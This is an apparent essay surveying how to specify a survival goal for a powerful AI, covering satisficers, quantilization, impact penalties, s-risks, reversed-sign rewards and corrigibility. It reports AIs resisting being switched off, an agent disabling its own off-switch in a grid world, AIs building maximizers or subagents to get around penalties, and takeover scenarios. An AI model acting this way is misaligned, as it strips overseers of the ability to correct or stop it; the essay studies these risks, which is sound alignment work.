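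Limiting the quantity is therefore not enough to make a goal modest. "Keep these eight billion people alive" covers a fixed number of people, but an AI that makes their survival as certain as it can is still a maximizer, and it still confines them. The goal also has to set a minimum probability of survival that counts as enough.

The usual objection to a minimum is that a satisficer might build a maximizer or turn itself into one. Suppose humanity's chance of surviving the century is only 90% and the minimum is 99%. The AI could work on pandemics, wars and asteroids one at a time, or it could build a second AI and tell it to make survival as likely as possible. Building the second AI would easily meet the minimum, and the first AI's goal doesn't rule it out, even though the second AI would confine everyone.

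The objection shows that a minimum permits this plan, not that the AI would choose it. If the open society already has a 99.9% chance, doing nothing also meets the minimum, and building a maximizer is only one of many acceptable plans. The danger is much greater when the world falls short of the minimum, because the AI then has to act, and building a maximizer may be the easiest way to reach it. The AI may also resist being switched off if it believes that humanity's chance would drop below 99% without it.

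### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is inside a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't understand English, so the person points it at a photograph of the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes, which moves her away from the centre by hurling her body into the sky.

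Forbidding the explosion doesn't help, because she then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The device also strongly avoids any future in which the user presses its Regret Button, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." In a note he added in 2024, he explained that the essay is about how much a superintelligence's goal would have to contain, and that he never meant that such an AI couldn't understand human values.

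In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the AI satisfies the terms of its goal in a way that defeats what its makers intended. For example, an AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their faces into a permanent grin. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is an AI that cures a woman's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body.

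The burning-building wish fails at first because it is about distance. As Yudkowsky points out, the user wanted the mother to go on living but wished for her to be further away. A wish for her to be alive a year later would rule out both the explosion and the broken neck. He then lists bad outcomes that such a wish would still allow. She might survive with horrible burns, be rescued by a giant purple monster and left traumatized, or end up alone on a desert island. But he ranks the monster above burning to death and the island above dying. In most of these cases she is alive but badly off, so they show that a survival wish omits a great deal, not that it fails to keep her alive. A few, such as a frozen head awaiting revival, depend on what counts as being alive.

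The wish was also for as much distance as possible. Suppose that, without the device, firefighters have a one in ten chance of getting her out, and an explosion has a one in a million chance. If the device simply resets time until she is outside, a rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. Now suppose the device favours distance, accepting a rescue that leaves her 30 metres away once in a billion times, but an explosion that throws her 300 metres once in a hundred times. That favours the explosion by a factor of ten million, which makes it 100 times as likely as the rescue. A reader of the essay made the same objection to Yudkowsky in general terms, saying that whether the device does something bizarre depends on how strongly the wish favours bizarre outcomes over common ones.

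### Choosing among ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed an AI design based on a similar idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as quantilization. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability

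$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $q=1$ it simply imitates people. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that is limited to actions a person might take.

The quantilizer is never more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution to take any particular action. If each action has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is zero or more, its expected cost therefore has a limit:

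$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans people might propose for protecting humanity involves confining everyone. A maximizer that ranks such a plan highest always chooses it. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ chooses such a plan at most one time in 1,000.

A 1-in-1,000 chance adds up if the AI makes many such decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, people drawing plans from the base distribution would have about a 10% chance of choosing confinement at least once, and the quantilizer could have a 63% chance. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The protection also depends on the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses several decision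 rules, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. With that kind of distribution, seizing control needn't be rarer than anything else, so picking at random offers little protection.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization's guarantee allows the AI's score to overrate actions but fails if the score can underrate them without limit. This limit is especially relevant to survival. People's plans may be acceptable on average because many plans with middling survival scores have benefits the score ignores, such as leaving people free. A quantilizer discards those plans and could be left with curfews and travel bans, which aren't bizarre and which a very cautious official would support.

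Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize them leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks but somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. If the demonstrations are already good, ranking them by a faulty score may make the result worse.

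Quantilization partly answers the objection about satisficers. MIRI explains that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize, provided that handing decisions to a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. If one human plan in a million involves this, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ chooses such a plan at most once in 100,000 times. But people increasingly hand difficult problems to powerful AIs, so such plans may not stay rare in a base distribution copied from human behaviour.

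### Paying for every change

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the AI's task as it is and charging it for changing the world. The AI maximizes

$$U=u-\mu R,$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty counts. They put a limit on $u$ that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, but no limit on $R$, so that success can't make up for an enormous impact.

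The penalty $R$ depends on how much the world in which the AI runs differs from one in which it was never turned on. In one version, the AI has to leave almost unchanged the probabilities of billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. These facts needn't matter in themselves, because an AI that took over the world would disturb many of them, and so would factories that ruined the harvest. The penalty could therefore cover side effects that a ban on killing leaves out, without anyone having to list them.

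Choosing $\mu$ is difficult. If it is very large, the AI does nothing, so the designers might lower it in small steps until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps might change nothing and the next might make the AI behave dangerously. There may be no safe setting, since people might report that the AI had acted at all, and that news could affect economic policy and the future of AI development.

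A low-impact AI is also poorly suited to rescuing people. If an asteroid is heading for the Earth, saving everyone is about as large an impact as an AI could have, so the penalty discourages it. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by using two AIs, each of which considers only cases in which the other is switched off. One supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser and the other the vertical one. Each expects the laser to miss without the other's coordinate, so each counts its own impact as low, and together they deflect the asteroid. This works only while neither can find out that the other is running. An AI that must raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 99% faces the same conflict between its goal and its penalty.

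Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. They give it some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $Q_i$ is how well the agent could then do on auxiliary goal $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase changes how well the agent could do on every goal that involves vases, so the agent has a reason to avoid it even if nobody mentioned vases.

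Turner and colleagues tried this in five tiny grid worlds. An agent without the penalty walked into a person pacing back and forth and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that had the penalty and could plan ahead got the best possible result in all five. A simpler version that learned by trial and error needed only five random auxiliary goals, although it still disabled the switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that in larger simulated worlds a single random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects.

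The result depends heavily on what the agent compares its actions with. A robot that compares them with a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase is gone in that world. An AI rewarded for saving a dying patient could have the same incentive to let the patient die afterwards. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

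But comparing one step at a time can miss slow harm. In their example, disabling the off-switch should incur a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one. At $\gamma=0.996$, that is 250. But the switch would not have taken effect until a step later, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Planning several steps ahead solved the problem in the grid world, where an episode lasted at most 20 steps. If factories' heat would ruin the harvest in thirty years, the AI would have to plan at least thirty years ahead.

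Rewarding an agent for keeping options open can also lead it to restrict other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that such an agent may interfere with other people's irreversible actions, because these could make its possible future tasks harder. They fixed this by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy, such as doing nothing, and proved that the fix works in deterministic environments.

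Researchers have not solved the basic problems. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still describe a formal definition of low impact as elusive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original version of Turner and colleagues' method has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety target. An agent may also get around an impact penalty by building other agents, as Armstrong discusses in *Subagents and impact measures*. The satisficer has much the same weakness.

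### Which statement tolerates most error

The three statements of the goal also lead to different results if the AI's concept of a person wrongly includes cells in a dish. Under the prohibition, the AI merely refuses to throw the cells away. A maximizer might replace people with cells because cells are easier to preserve, and an AI with a minimum might do so because cells take fewer resources to keep alive. If the concept instead leaves out people in comas, none of the three statements protects them.

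The prohibition therefore handles an overly broad concept best. But a gap in the meaning of "kill" could still let everyone die. The gap around side effects is serious because an AI seeking the Earth's resources could cause people's deaths without aiming to. The minimum covers every cause of death, including those its designers never thought of.

The minimum tolerates the most error, including bad estimates, if developers set it below what an open society already achieves. The AI then doesn't have to take charge of people's lives to meet it. Using a quantilizer, which favors ordinary plans, might also stop the AI from meeting the minimum by keeping human cells alive in a dish, although that depends on the base distribution.

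A minimum leaves a lot unprotected. The AI may risk the last percentage point for the sake of its other goals. If the target is humanity's survival, a few thousand people may be enough to meet it. The confined society passes the 99% test by a wider margin than the open one, so a minimum gives the AI no reason to choose the open society if confinement makes its other work slightly easier.

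## Near misses: survival that people would reject, and outcomes worse than extinction

An AI that keeps everyone alive indoors under constant watch has achieved a survival goal, but the people indoors might not consider it a success. They could object that they never agreed to it, that their lives are bad, or that humanity has lost the future it might have had. Some of these objections can apply without the others.

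### When survival counts as success

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying, or in a way that turns them into extremely different people. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them approve of it, they would all count as dead, even though their bodies were still alive. People whose brains an AI scans and runs as computer programs, or "uploads", also count as dead, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. But humans who decide, with full information, to turn themselves into something very unlike humans don't count as dead.

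Soares used a similar standard in his 2023 exchange with Christiano, when he said that most people would call it death if an AI stored a scan of someone's brain and later ran an altered version. Two forecasters could therefore predict exactly the same AI behavior and still disagree about whether everyone dies.

Consent counts only if people give it beforehand, since people with rewired brains would say they were delighted. Even prior consent can mean little when the alternative is death. If an AI is about to block the sunlight and offers everyone a place in a simulated world, nearly everyone will accept. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* lists "ambiguously-consensually-uploaded" among the possible fates of biological humans 10 to 80 years after a fairly gentle arrival of superintelligence. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*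 adds that marketing, persuasion and addiction already lead people to act against what they really value, and that AI is likely to make such techniques much more effective. If so, an AI could get everyone to agree to almost anything.

A welfare standard measures how good people's lives are, whether or not they agreed to them. If it counts only feelings, the rewired brains meet it. It also covers beings other than the human survivors, including some that nobody may have consulted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that an AI indifferent to suffering might create minds that suffer because they are useful to it, such as workers or minds in simulations of the Earth's history. Eight billion humans could be content with their lives without ever learning that these minds were suffering.

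The Center calls such an outcome an s-risk, short for suffering risk, if the amount of suffering is significant on a cosmic scale. Its example is an event that creates $10^{25}$ unhappy beings in a future that already contains $10^{35}$ happy ones. Because there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, many people would consider that future a triumph overall. But there would be more than a million billion unhappy beings for every human now alive. Whether the happiness makes up for this depends on how much happiness someone thinks it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

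Judging outcomes by the long-run future gives different answers again. MacAskill separates the chance of "surviving", by which he means avoiding a future worth almost nothing, from "flourishing", which is how good the future is if we survive. If value grows in proportion to resources, and an AI leaves humans the Earth but takes the galaxies, humanity has failed to survive in this sense even though nobody has died. In one of MacAskill's examples, the chance of surviving is 99%, but the future achieves only 1% of its potential if we survive. The expected loss from not surviving is then $0.01\times0.01$, or a hundredth of 1% of the potential value. The expected loss from failing to flourish is $0.99\times0.99$, or about 98%, which is almost 10,000 times as much.

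| Outcome | Consent | Welfare | Long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep the Earth and an AI takes the galaxies | Most would accept their own conditions | Good | Nearly all lost, if value grows with resources |
| An AI rewires everyone to be content | Fails | Good, if only feelings count | Probably poor, if the change is permanent |
| An AI moves people into a pleasant simulation without asking | Fails, unless they would accept it on reflection | Good, if the simulated people are conscious | Depends on what the AI does with the rest |
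| People refuse an AI's help and stay poor | Passes | Bad | Open, if they can recover later |

Acceptable survival is a consent standard. It suits a survival target because it requires no theory of the good life, and an outcome can meet it even if someone else gets the galaxies. But consent can't settle every case, because a child born under the AI's rule never had a chance to agree to it. Someone has to judge on the child's behalf, presumably by how well the child lives.

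### Preferring extinction

In the 2023 discussion, one commenter asked why an AI with one part in a trillion of kindness wouldn't also have other slight human-like desires. It might enjoy watching its enemies suffer or having arbitrary power over others. The commenter thought that, from a purely selfish perspective, they might rather die with everyone else at the hands of a misaligned AI than find out what all its desires together would lead it to do with humanity.

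This preference rests partly on the commenter's unusual hope of continuing as copies or simulations elsewhere in the multiverse, though the commenter admitted to being very confused about the philosophy. People who think death is the end have more to lose by dying. They might still prefer death to torture, but they would probably endure a good deal before preferring to die.

Christiano had allowed that an AI could be spiteful, but he thought spite was much less likely to develop in machine learning than in human evolution, because it gives an AI no obvious advantage during training. If an AI made threats, he expected them to be tactical rather than instinctive. The commenter suggested that spite could come from training AIs to compete with each other, or from trying to teach them fairness or justice. The attempt to teach justice would be a near miss, because the developers would be aiming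 for a virtue and would get a desire to punish. People's sense of justice often includes that desire, so an AI that learned justice from them might well learn it too.

They also disagreed about how to describe the danger. The commenter worried that people who heard Christiano's estimate of a 50% chance of death would imagine a small utopia in the other 50%. Someone who expects to die of old age anyway might prefer that gamble to delaying AI indefinitely. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of death, and that differences of this size hardly matter in practice. He also doubted that misaligned AI was the main source of s-risks.

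Christiano's figure is an estimate of bare survival, so the commenter's point about the other 50% still stands. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* comes closer to estimating acceptable survival, because it counts unwanted changes to people as deaths. It guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die and there is about a 25% chance of extinction. It warns that survivors could still meet fates as bad as death, or worse. It considers AIs that actively want to harm humans unlikely, and puts the chance that such desires lead to many deaths at 8%.

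### The zone around the target

Commenters on *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* argued about what kind of AI survivors would live under. One thought that if humanity avoids extinction, the default outcome is a single dominant AI that narrowly misses alignment and creates a large amount of suffering. This commenter pictured alignment as a tiny target surrounded by a zone of almost-alignment. An AI in that zone would keep people alive but lock them out of some important part of what they value. The commenter argued that there are many such parts and that missing one or two is enough to make life bad, so life would be bad under most AIs in the zone.

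This applies the fragility argument to the survivors' own lives instead of to the galaxies, and the argument is weaker there. People live without sight, without children or in exile from everyone they grew up with, and most of them want to go on living. Some losses are much worse than these, particularly if an AI makes them permanent for everyone.

A second commenter doubted that many outcomes would fall in the zone, because misaligned AIs would mostly kill people. This commenter expected that after a failed attempt at alignment, the AI might pursue a proxy, such as keeping its reward signal switched on. Alternatively, training might accidentally produce a "daemon", an optimizer inside the system with goals of its own, which then takes over. In either case, the commenter thought, the universe would probably end up without people, because the concept of a person is complicated to specify and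 neither goal would be reliably tied to it.

The first commenter replied that these were cases of extinction, so they couldn't show what happens when people survive. The second answered with Bayes' theorem. Let $a$ be the chance that the AI is aligned and $s$ the chance that people survive if it isn't. If everyone survives under an aligned AI, the chance that survivors are living under a misaligned one is

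$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{(1-a)\,s}{a+(1-a)\,s}.$$

If the chance of alignment is 30% and the chance of survival under misalignment is 10%, people survive under an aligned AI in 30% of cases and under a misaligned one in 7%. Misaligned AIs then account for 19% of the cases in which people survive (7 out of 37). If the chance of survival under misalignment is 50%, they account for 54% (35 out of 65).

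| Chance of alignment | Misaligned share, $s=10\%$ | Misaligned share, $s=50\%$ | Misaligned share, $s=75\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 82% | 87% |
| 30% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| 60% | 6% | 25% | 33% |

The last column uses the 25% chance of extinction from *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. That estimate is only for misaligned AIs that succeed in taking over, and not all of them would.

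Both commenters reasoned correctly from their beliefs. The first thought full alignment was extremely unlikely and that many kinds of misalignment would not kill everyone. The second thought the chance of alignment was not that low and that survival under misalignment was rare. Christiano's argument about small amounts of kindness, if it is right, supports the first commenter's view of survival, because it implies that people would survive misaligned AI more often.

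A more tolerant survival target also raises the share of survivors who live under a flawed AI, because a flawed AI can meet it more easily. A larger share does not by itself mean that anything has got worse. When $s$ rises from 10% to 50% in the example, the chance of surviving under an aligned AI stays at 30%. The chance of surviving at all rises from 37% to 65%, and the additional survivors would otherwise have died.

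Whether they are better off depends on how they live. Let an aligned future be worth 1, extinction 0, and survival under a misaligned AI an average of $v$. The expected value is then

$$0.3+0.7\,s\,v,$$

so raising $s$ helps if $v$ is positive and hurts if it is negative. Because $v$ is an average, a few terrible cases can decide its sign. Suppose most misaligned survivors have lives half as good as those in an aligned future, but a small fraction $p$ suffer torment a hundred times as bad as an aligned future is good. The average falls below zero once $p$ exceeds about half a percent. At $p=0.1\%$, a more tolerant target is clearly worth having, and at $p=1\%$ it does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate the chance of torment anywhere near that precisely, and people also disagree about whether torment is a hundred times as bad or a million.

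The second commenter's reassurance is also weaker if developers deliberately aim at survival. That commenter expected failures to kill people because a faulty goal would have no reliable connection to them. An AI that has learned a survival goal well enough to act on it does have that connection, so its remaining errors are more likely to leave people alive. A third participant thought most dystopias would turn into extinction fairly quickly, because humans would be a burden to AIs in a ruthless struggle for resources. The exception was a world where constraints on the AIs prevent human extinction, and this participant argued that the constraints would then determine the rules. If the only constraint is that people stay alive, every other part of their lives depends on what is convenient for the AI.

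A near miss could also happen without the AI misunderstanding anything. An AI perfectly aligned with a handful of powerful people would give everyone else's values no weight. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* raises the concern that AI could concentrate power this way. At present, many people's preferences steer society, and the mixture is more moderate and more reliably benevolent than a random individual's preferences. The post also notes that many past cultures admired people for conquering others and forcing them to submit.

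Servitude could continue even after machines do all work better than people, because that would remove only the economic motive, and some rulers have enjoyed the submission more than the work. Such a ruler would want the subjects alive, so people would almost certainly survive, but very probably in conditions they would find unacceptable. Rulers who were merely selfish might give everyone else a comfortable life, since it would take almost none of their resources.

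### Tomasik's near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with nearly human values might cause much more suffering than one with very different values. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular interest in minds like ours. As developers bring an AI's goals closer to what people care about, it becomes more likely to create beings that humans would sympathize with, and to get something about them wrong.

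In his first example, SignFlip, humans give an AI a perfect representation $V$ of everything they value and ask it to maximize $V$. A cosmic ray then flips one sign in its memory, so the AI maximizes $-V$ and fills every galaxy it can reach with whatever people consider worst. The better the humans specified their values, the more accurately the AI can find the opposite. Tomasik calls this a toy example, since error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. He is slightly more worried that a programmer could misplace a minus sign, though independent teams checking each other's work could reduce that risk too.

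People make such mistakes in writing. In 2016, John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, received a fraudulent email asking for his password. A campaign IT staffer meant to reply that it was "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a correct reply or gibberish would have been fine, and that only an almost perfect reply could cause the opposite of what its writer intended.

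In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It creates slightly abnormal brains that suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Their suffering is far less intense than in SignFlip because the AI isn't trying to cause it, but there could be an enormous number of them. Concern for more kinds of creature might increase that number. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude neuron count an AI could simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one human. Someone who thinks a cow's suffering counts for more than a twenty-eighth of a human's would consider a universe full of unhappy cows worse than one full of unhappy humans.

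An AI whose goal is the survival of only the people who already exist would avoid MisconfiguredMinds, because it would have no reason to create anyone. An AI whose goal is humanity's survival might create new people and get their minds wrong.

Tomasik also calculates whether trying to teach an AI to oppose suffering could make things worse. Suppose that by default the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while an AI whose goal has its sign reversed would create the maximum possible suffering. If the chance of a reversed sign is more than one in a million, the attempt increases expected suffering. At one in 100,000, expected suffering is about ten times the default level, even if the AI removes all suffering whenever the sign is right.

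The calculation depends on how much worse things could get. The universe would contain very few paperclips by default, so an AI that wanted to minimize them could destroy only a few, whereas one with the right sign could make astronomical numbers of them. The same is true of happiness if suffering is ignored. Tomasik jokes about the moral view that only happiness matters, but notes that it would be safer in SignFlip than a view that also counts suffering. Its worst outcome is a universe without happiness, which needn't contain any suffering.

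He compares the overall risk to the Laffer curve, which shows a tax raising no money at a rate of 0%, or at 100% if nobody then earns anything, and the most somewhere in between. Without any alignment research, developers don't point AI towards human values, so near misses hardly occur. Perfect alignment research would also prevent them. The risk is highest somewhere between these extremes, so whether more research increases it depends on which side of the peak we are on.

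In a toy model, an AI ends up aimed at human values with probability $x$, and if it does, it matches them exactly with probability $x$ too. The probability of a near miss is therefore $x(1-x)$. If research raises $x$ from 0.2 to 0.3, the chance of a near miss rises from 16% to 21%. If it raises $x$ from 0.8 to 0.9, that chance falls from 16% to 9%. The chance of full success, $x^2$, rises in both cases. Judging whether research is a mistake when $x$ is below 0.5 therefore requires weighing the extra near misses against the extra successes.

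Tomasik has considerable doubts about all this. He calls the one-in-a-million calculation simplistic and says he has no overall opinion on whether it makes concern for suffering harmful. An AI with slightly wrong ideas about happy minds might still know enough about human values to avoid the worst forms of agony, such as torture, whereas a paperclip maximizer would simulate creatures in agony if that were useful to it. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created far fewer conscious beings than an aligned AI would, and therefore perhaps less suffering. He suspects that cases like SignFlip, even if very unlikely, may be terrible enough to outweigh these points, but says he doesn't know enough to have firm views.

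The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that the worst of these outcomes seem much less likely than extinction. It adds that aligning AI with what people intend is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing them, since a misaligned AI need not cause astronomical suffering, and people can intend terrible things. In 2016, the Center argued that creating a great deal of happiness without suffering is like hitting a bull's-eye, especially if value is fragile, while avoiding whole classes of very bad outcomes could be easier.

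That argument resembles the case for a survival target. In both, we stop aiming for the best future in the hope that a more modest goal will tolerate more error. But extinction is among the worst results for a survival target, while someone who cares mainly about suffering may prefer it to many futures in which people live.

### A reversed sign in practice

Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people rated highly. While reorganizing their code, they accidentally introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate worst (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019).

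A reversed reward would usually have produced gibberish. Training also penalized the model for drifting too far from the original model's writing, and reversing the whole formula would have rewarded that drift. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty and the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, like the cord that any worker in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line.

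This closely parallels Podesta's email. The program worked perfectly except for the direction of its goal, whereas a thoroughly broken one would have produced nonsense. The raters' instructions described the text the developers least wanted, so they effectively specified what the reversed model would write. If the instructions hadn't singled out explicit text, the model would have had to find something else that people disliked.

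We can't infer from the bug how likely a reversed sign is in an AI with real power. Anyone who had read a few lines of the model's output during the night would have seen that something was wrong, and developers now test models far more than they tested GPT-2. An AI whose goal was reversed from the start of training would probably do obviously terrible things long before it could do them on a large scale. A reversal is more dangerous if it happens late, when the system already has power, or in a part of the goal that rarely affects its behaviour in tests.

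### Keeping the goal away from torment

Yudkowsky proposes limiting the damage from such errors through "Separation from hyperexistential risk". A hyperexistential catastrophe is one much worse than everyone dying. He argues that developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that would cause such a catastrophe, so that no small error can turn it into one that would. Tomasik thinks this kind of research is probably a better way to reduce near misses than increasing or decreasing alignment research in general.

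Developers might get separation by giving the AI a decoy, a clause in its goal that makes a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it the worst thing in the universe. If the goal's sign flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Yudkowsky considered this and rejected it because the AI would realize that nobody has any reason to make the papers except that its own goal mentions them. It could therefore prevent them by deleting the clause from its successors, which would then lack the protection.

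He preferred the more thorough solution of never giving early AIs a full account of human values, especially the parts that identify things worse than death. An AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids unnecessary effects on the world doesn't need to know which tortures are worse than others to avoid torturing anyone.

A survival goal fits this advice well. The reasoning here is an inference from Yudkowsky's principle and Tomasik's examples, since neither writer develops it for a survival goal. If an AI scores outcomes only by whether people are alive, reversing its goal would lead it to kill them. That is as bad as an unaligned AI using people for their atoms, but no worse. If it scores outcomes by a full account of human welfare, reversing its goal would lead it to keep people alive and in torment.

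Tomasik's calculation then gives a very different answer. Suppose people have a 50% chance of surviving an AI that has no survival goal and are certain to survive one whose survival goal works. If the goal's sign has a chance $p$ of being reversed, adding the goal gives them a survival chance of $1-p$. The goal makes things worse only if $p$ is above 50%, whereas the threshold in Tomasik's calculation about suffering is one in a million. Even if people had a 90% chance of surviving without the goal, the threshold would be 10%.

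The wording of the goal still matters. Suppose developers state the goal as a prohibition and deduct a point for each person the AI kills. If the goal is reversed, the AI earns a point for each killing, and once it has killed everyone, it can earn more only by creating new people to kill. Limiting the prohibition to people who are already alive avoids this, because each of them can die only once. Awarding points for people being alive also avoids it.

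| What earns or loses points | Result if the AI pursues the goal | Result if the sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Points for existing people being alive | They live, in any condition | They die |
| Points off for each killing, including of people not yet born | The AI kills nobody | The AI creates people in order to kill them |
| Points for good lives and points off for bad ones | People live well | People live in torment |
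| Points for good lives and nothing for anything else | People live well | Nobody lives well; they may be dead or miserable |

Threats work in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that in a conflict between a compassionate side and an uncompassionate one, the uncompassionate side could threaten to cause suffering to get what it wants. An enemy who wants concessions from an AI that cares only about human survival can threaten to kill people. Threatening to torture them would be pointless, because the AI wouldn't mind. If the AI cares about welfare, torture becomes the most effective threat.

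Threatening to torture people would give an enemy no leverage over an AI whose only goal is to keep them alive, because the AI would be indifferent to their suffering. For the same reason, it would be willing to torture them itself if that made their survival slightly more certain or took slightly fewer resources. It is unlikely to look for ways to hurt people, but its goal doesn't rule out confinement, sedation or lifelong pain.

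Adding welfare to the goal would address this, but it brings back the detail that made the full-values target fragile, since the developers have to specify what makes a life good and may leave something out. It also adds another place for a sign error. If the AI has separate terms for survival and welfare, a bug that reverses only the welfare term makes it keep people alive and make them miserable. If survival is the only term, a reversed sign would at worst make the AI kill people.

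The goal in the last row of the table is a compromise, and it corresponds to Tomasik's view on which only happiness matters. If its sign is reversed, the AI has no reason to prefer misery to death, and killing people would often be the simplest way to ensure that nobody lives well. But even with the right sign, the goal ranks a life of agony as no worse than no life at all, so an AI that can't give someone a good life has no reason to spare them a terrible one.

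Developers could instead use a yes-or-no test based on consent, in which the AI earns a point for each person who is alive in conditions they would have accepted beforehand, and nothing otherwise. An AI that follows this goal correctly has a reason to avoid confining or rewiring people. If the goal were reversed, the AI would get no more reward for tormenting people than for killing them painlessly. The test needs far less detail than a full account of welfare, because people can do most of the judging themselves. However, the AI still has to understand what counts as acceptance, and it must not count agreement that it obtained through threats.

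## Whether a roughly right goal would be corrected later

A mistaken idea of what people have consented to does far less harm if they can correct it next month than if they never can. Katja Grace therefore thinks much depends on whether an AI takes over suddenly. If AI merely becomes a large part of how the world runs, people can keep modifying AI systems, changing their uses and building new ones. It then matters how fast people correct the AIs' goals compared with how fast the AIs gain influence.

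As a rough illustration, suppose AIs make one in 64 of the world's important decisions, and this share doubles six times, until they make all of them. Suppose also that developers halve the remaining error in the AIs' goals every year.

| AI influence doubles every | Time until AIs decide everything | Share of the error left |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 years | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 6 years | 1.6% |
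| 3 months | 18 months | 35% |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 92% |

The last row resembles the case that worries Grace, in which one AI abruptly takes control and keeps whatever goals it has at that moment. She agrees that imperfect alignment is a big problem in that case, though she isn't sure all value would be lost. For the slower cases, she points out that the world already contains many forces that don't share broad human values, including corporations, political competition and some very strange individuals. Laws and social pressure keep these roughly in check without being perfectly aligned themselves. She doesn't find it obvious that somewhat misaligned AI would be worse.

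Grace calls these empirical questions and says she hasn't seen much analysis of them. Her comparison with corporations is only partly encouraging, because courts can fine or imprison the people in a corporation. The table also depends on developers being able to see every error and the AI letting them fix it.

### An AI that helps with its own repair

An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, since a successor with a different goal would do less to achieve the original one. A corrigible AI, as Christiano describes it, would help people make the change.

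Suppose an AI wrongly believes that its overseer wants everyone kept indoors for safety. It can still predict that she would object to being lied to, or to having the off-switch disabled, because this is much easier than working out everything she values. So it tells her about its plan, lets her stop it, and helps her improve its understanding of what she wants. When it helps design a successor, it tries to build one that serves her actual preferences rather than its own mistaken version of them. The successor starts with a smaller error and behaves the same way.

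Christiano contrasts this with an AI that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. If the copy is slightly wrong, the AI and the overseer become opponents, and the AI passes the mistake on to its successors.

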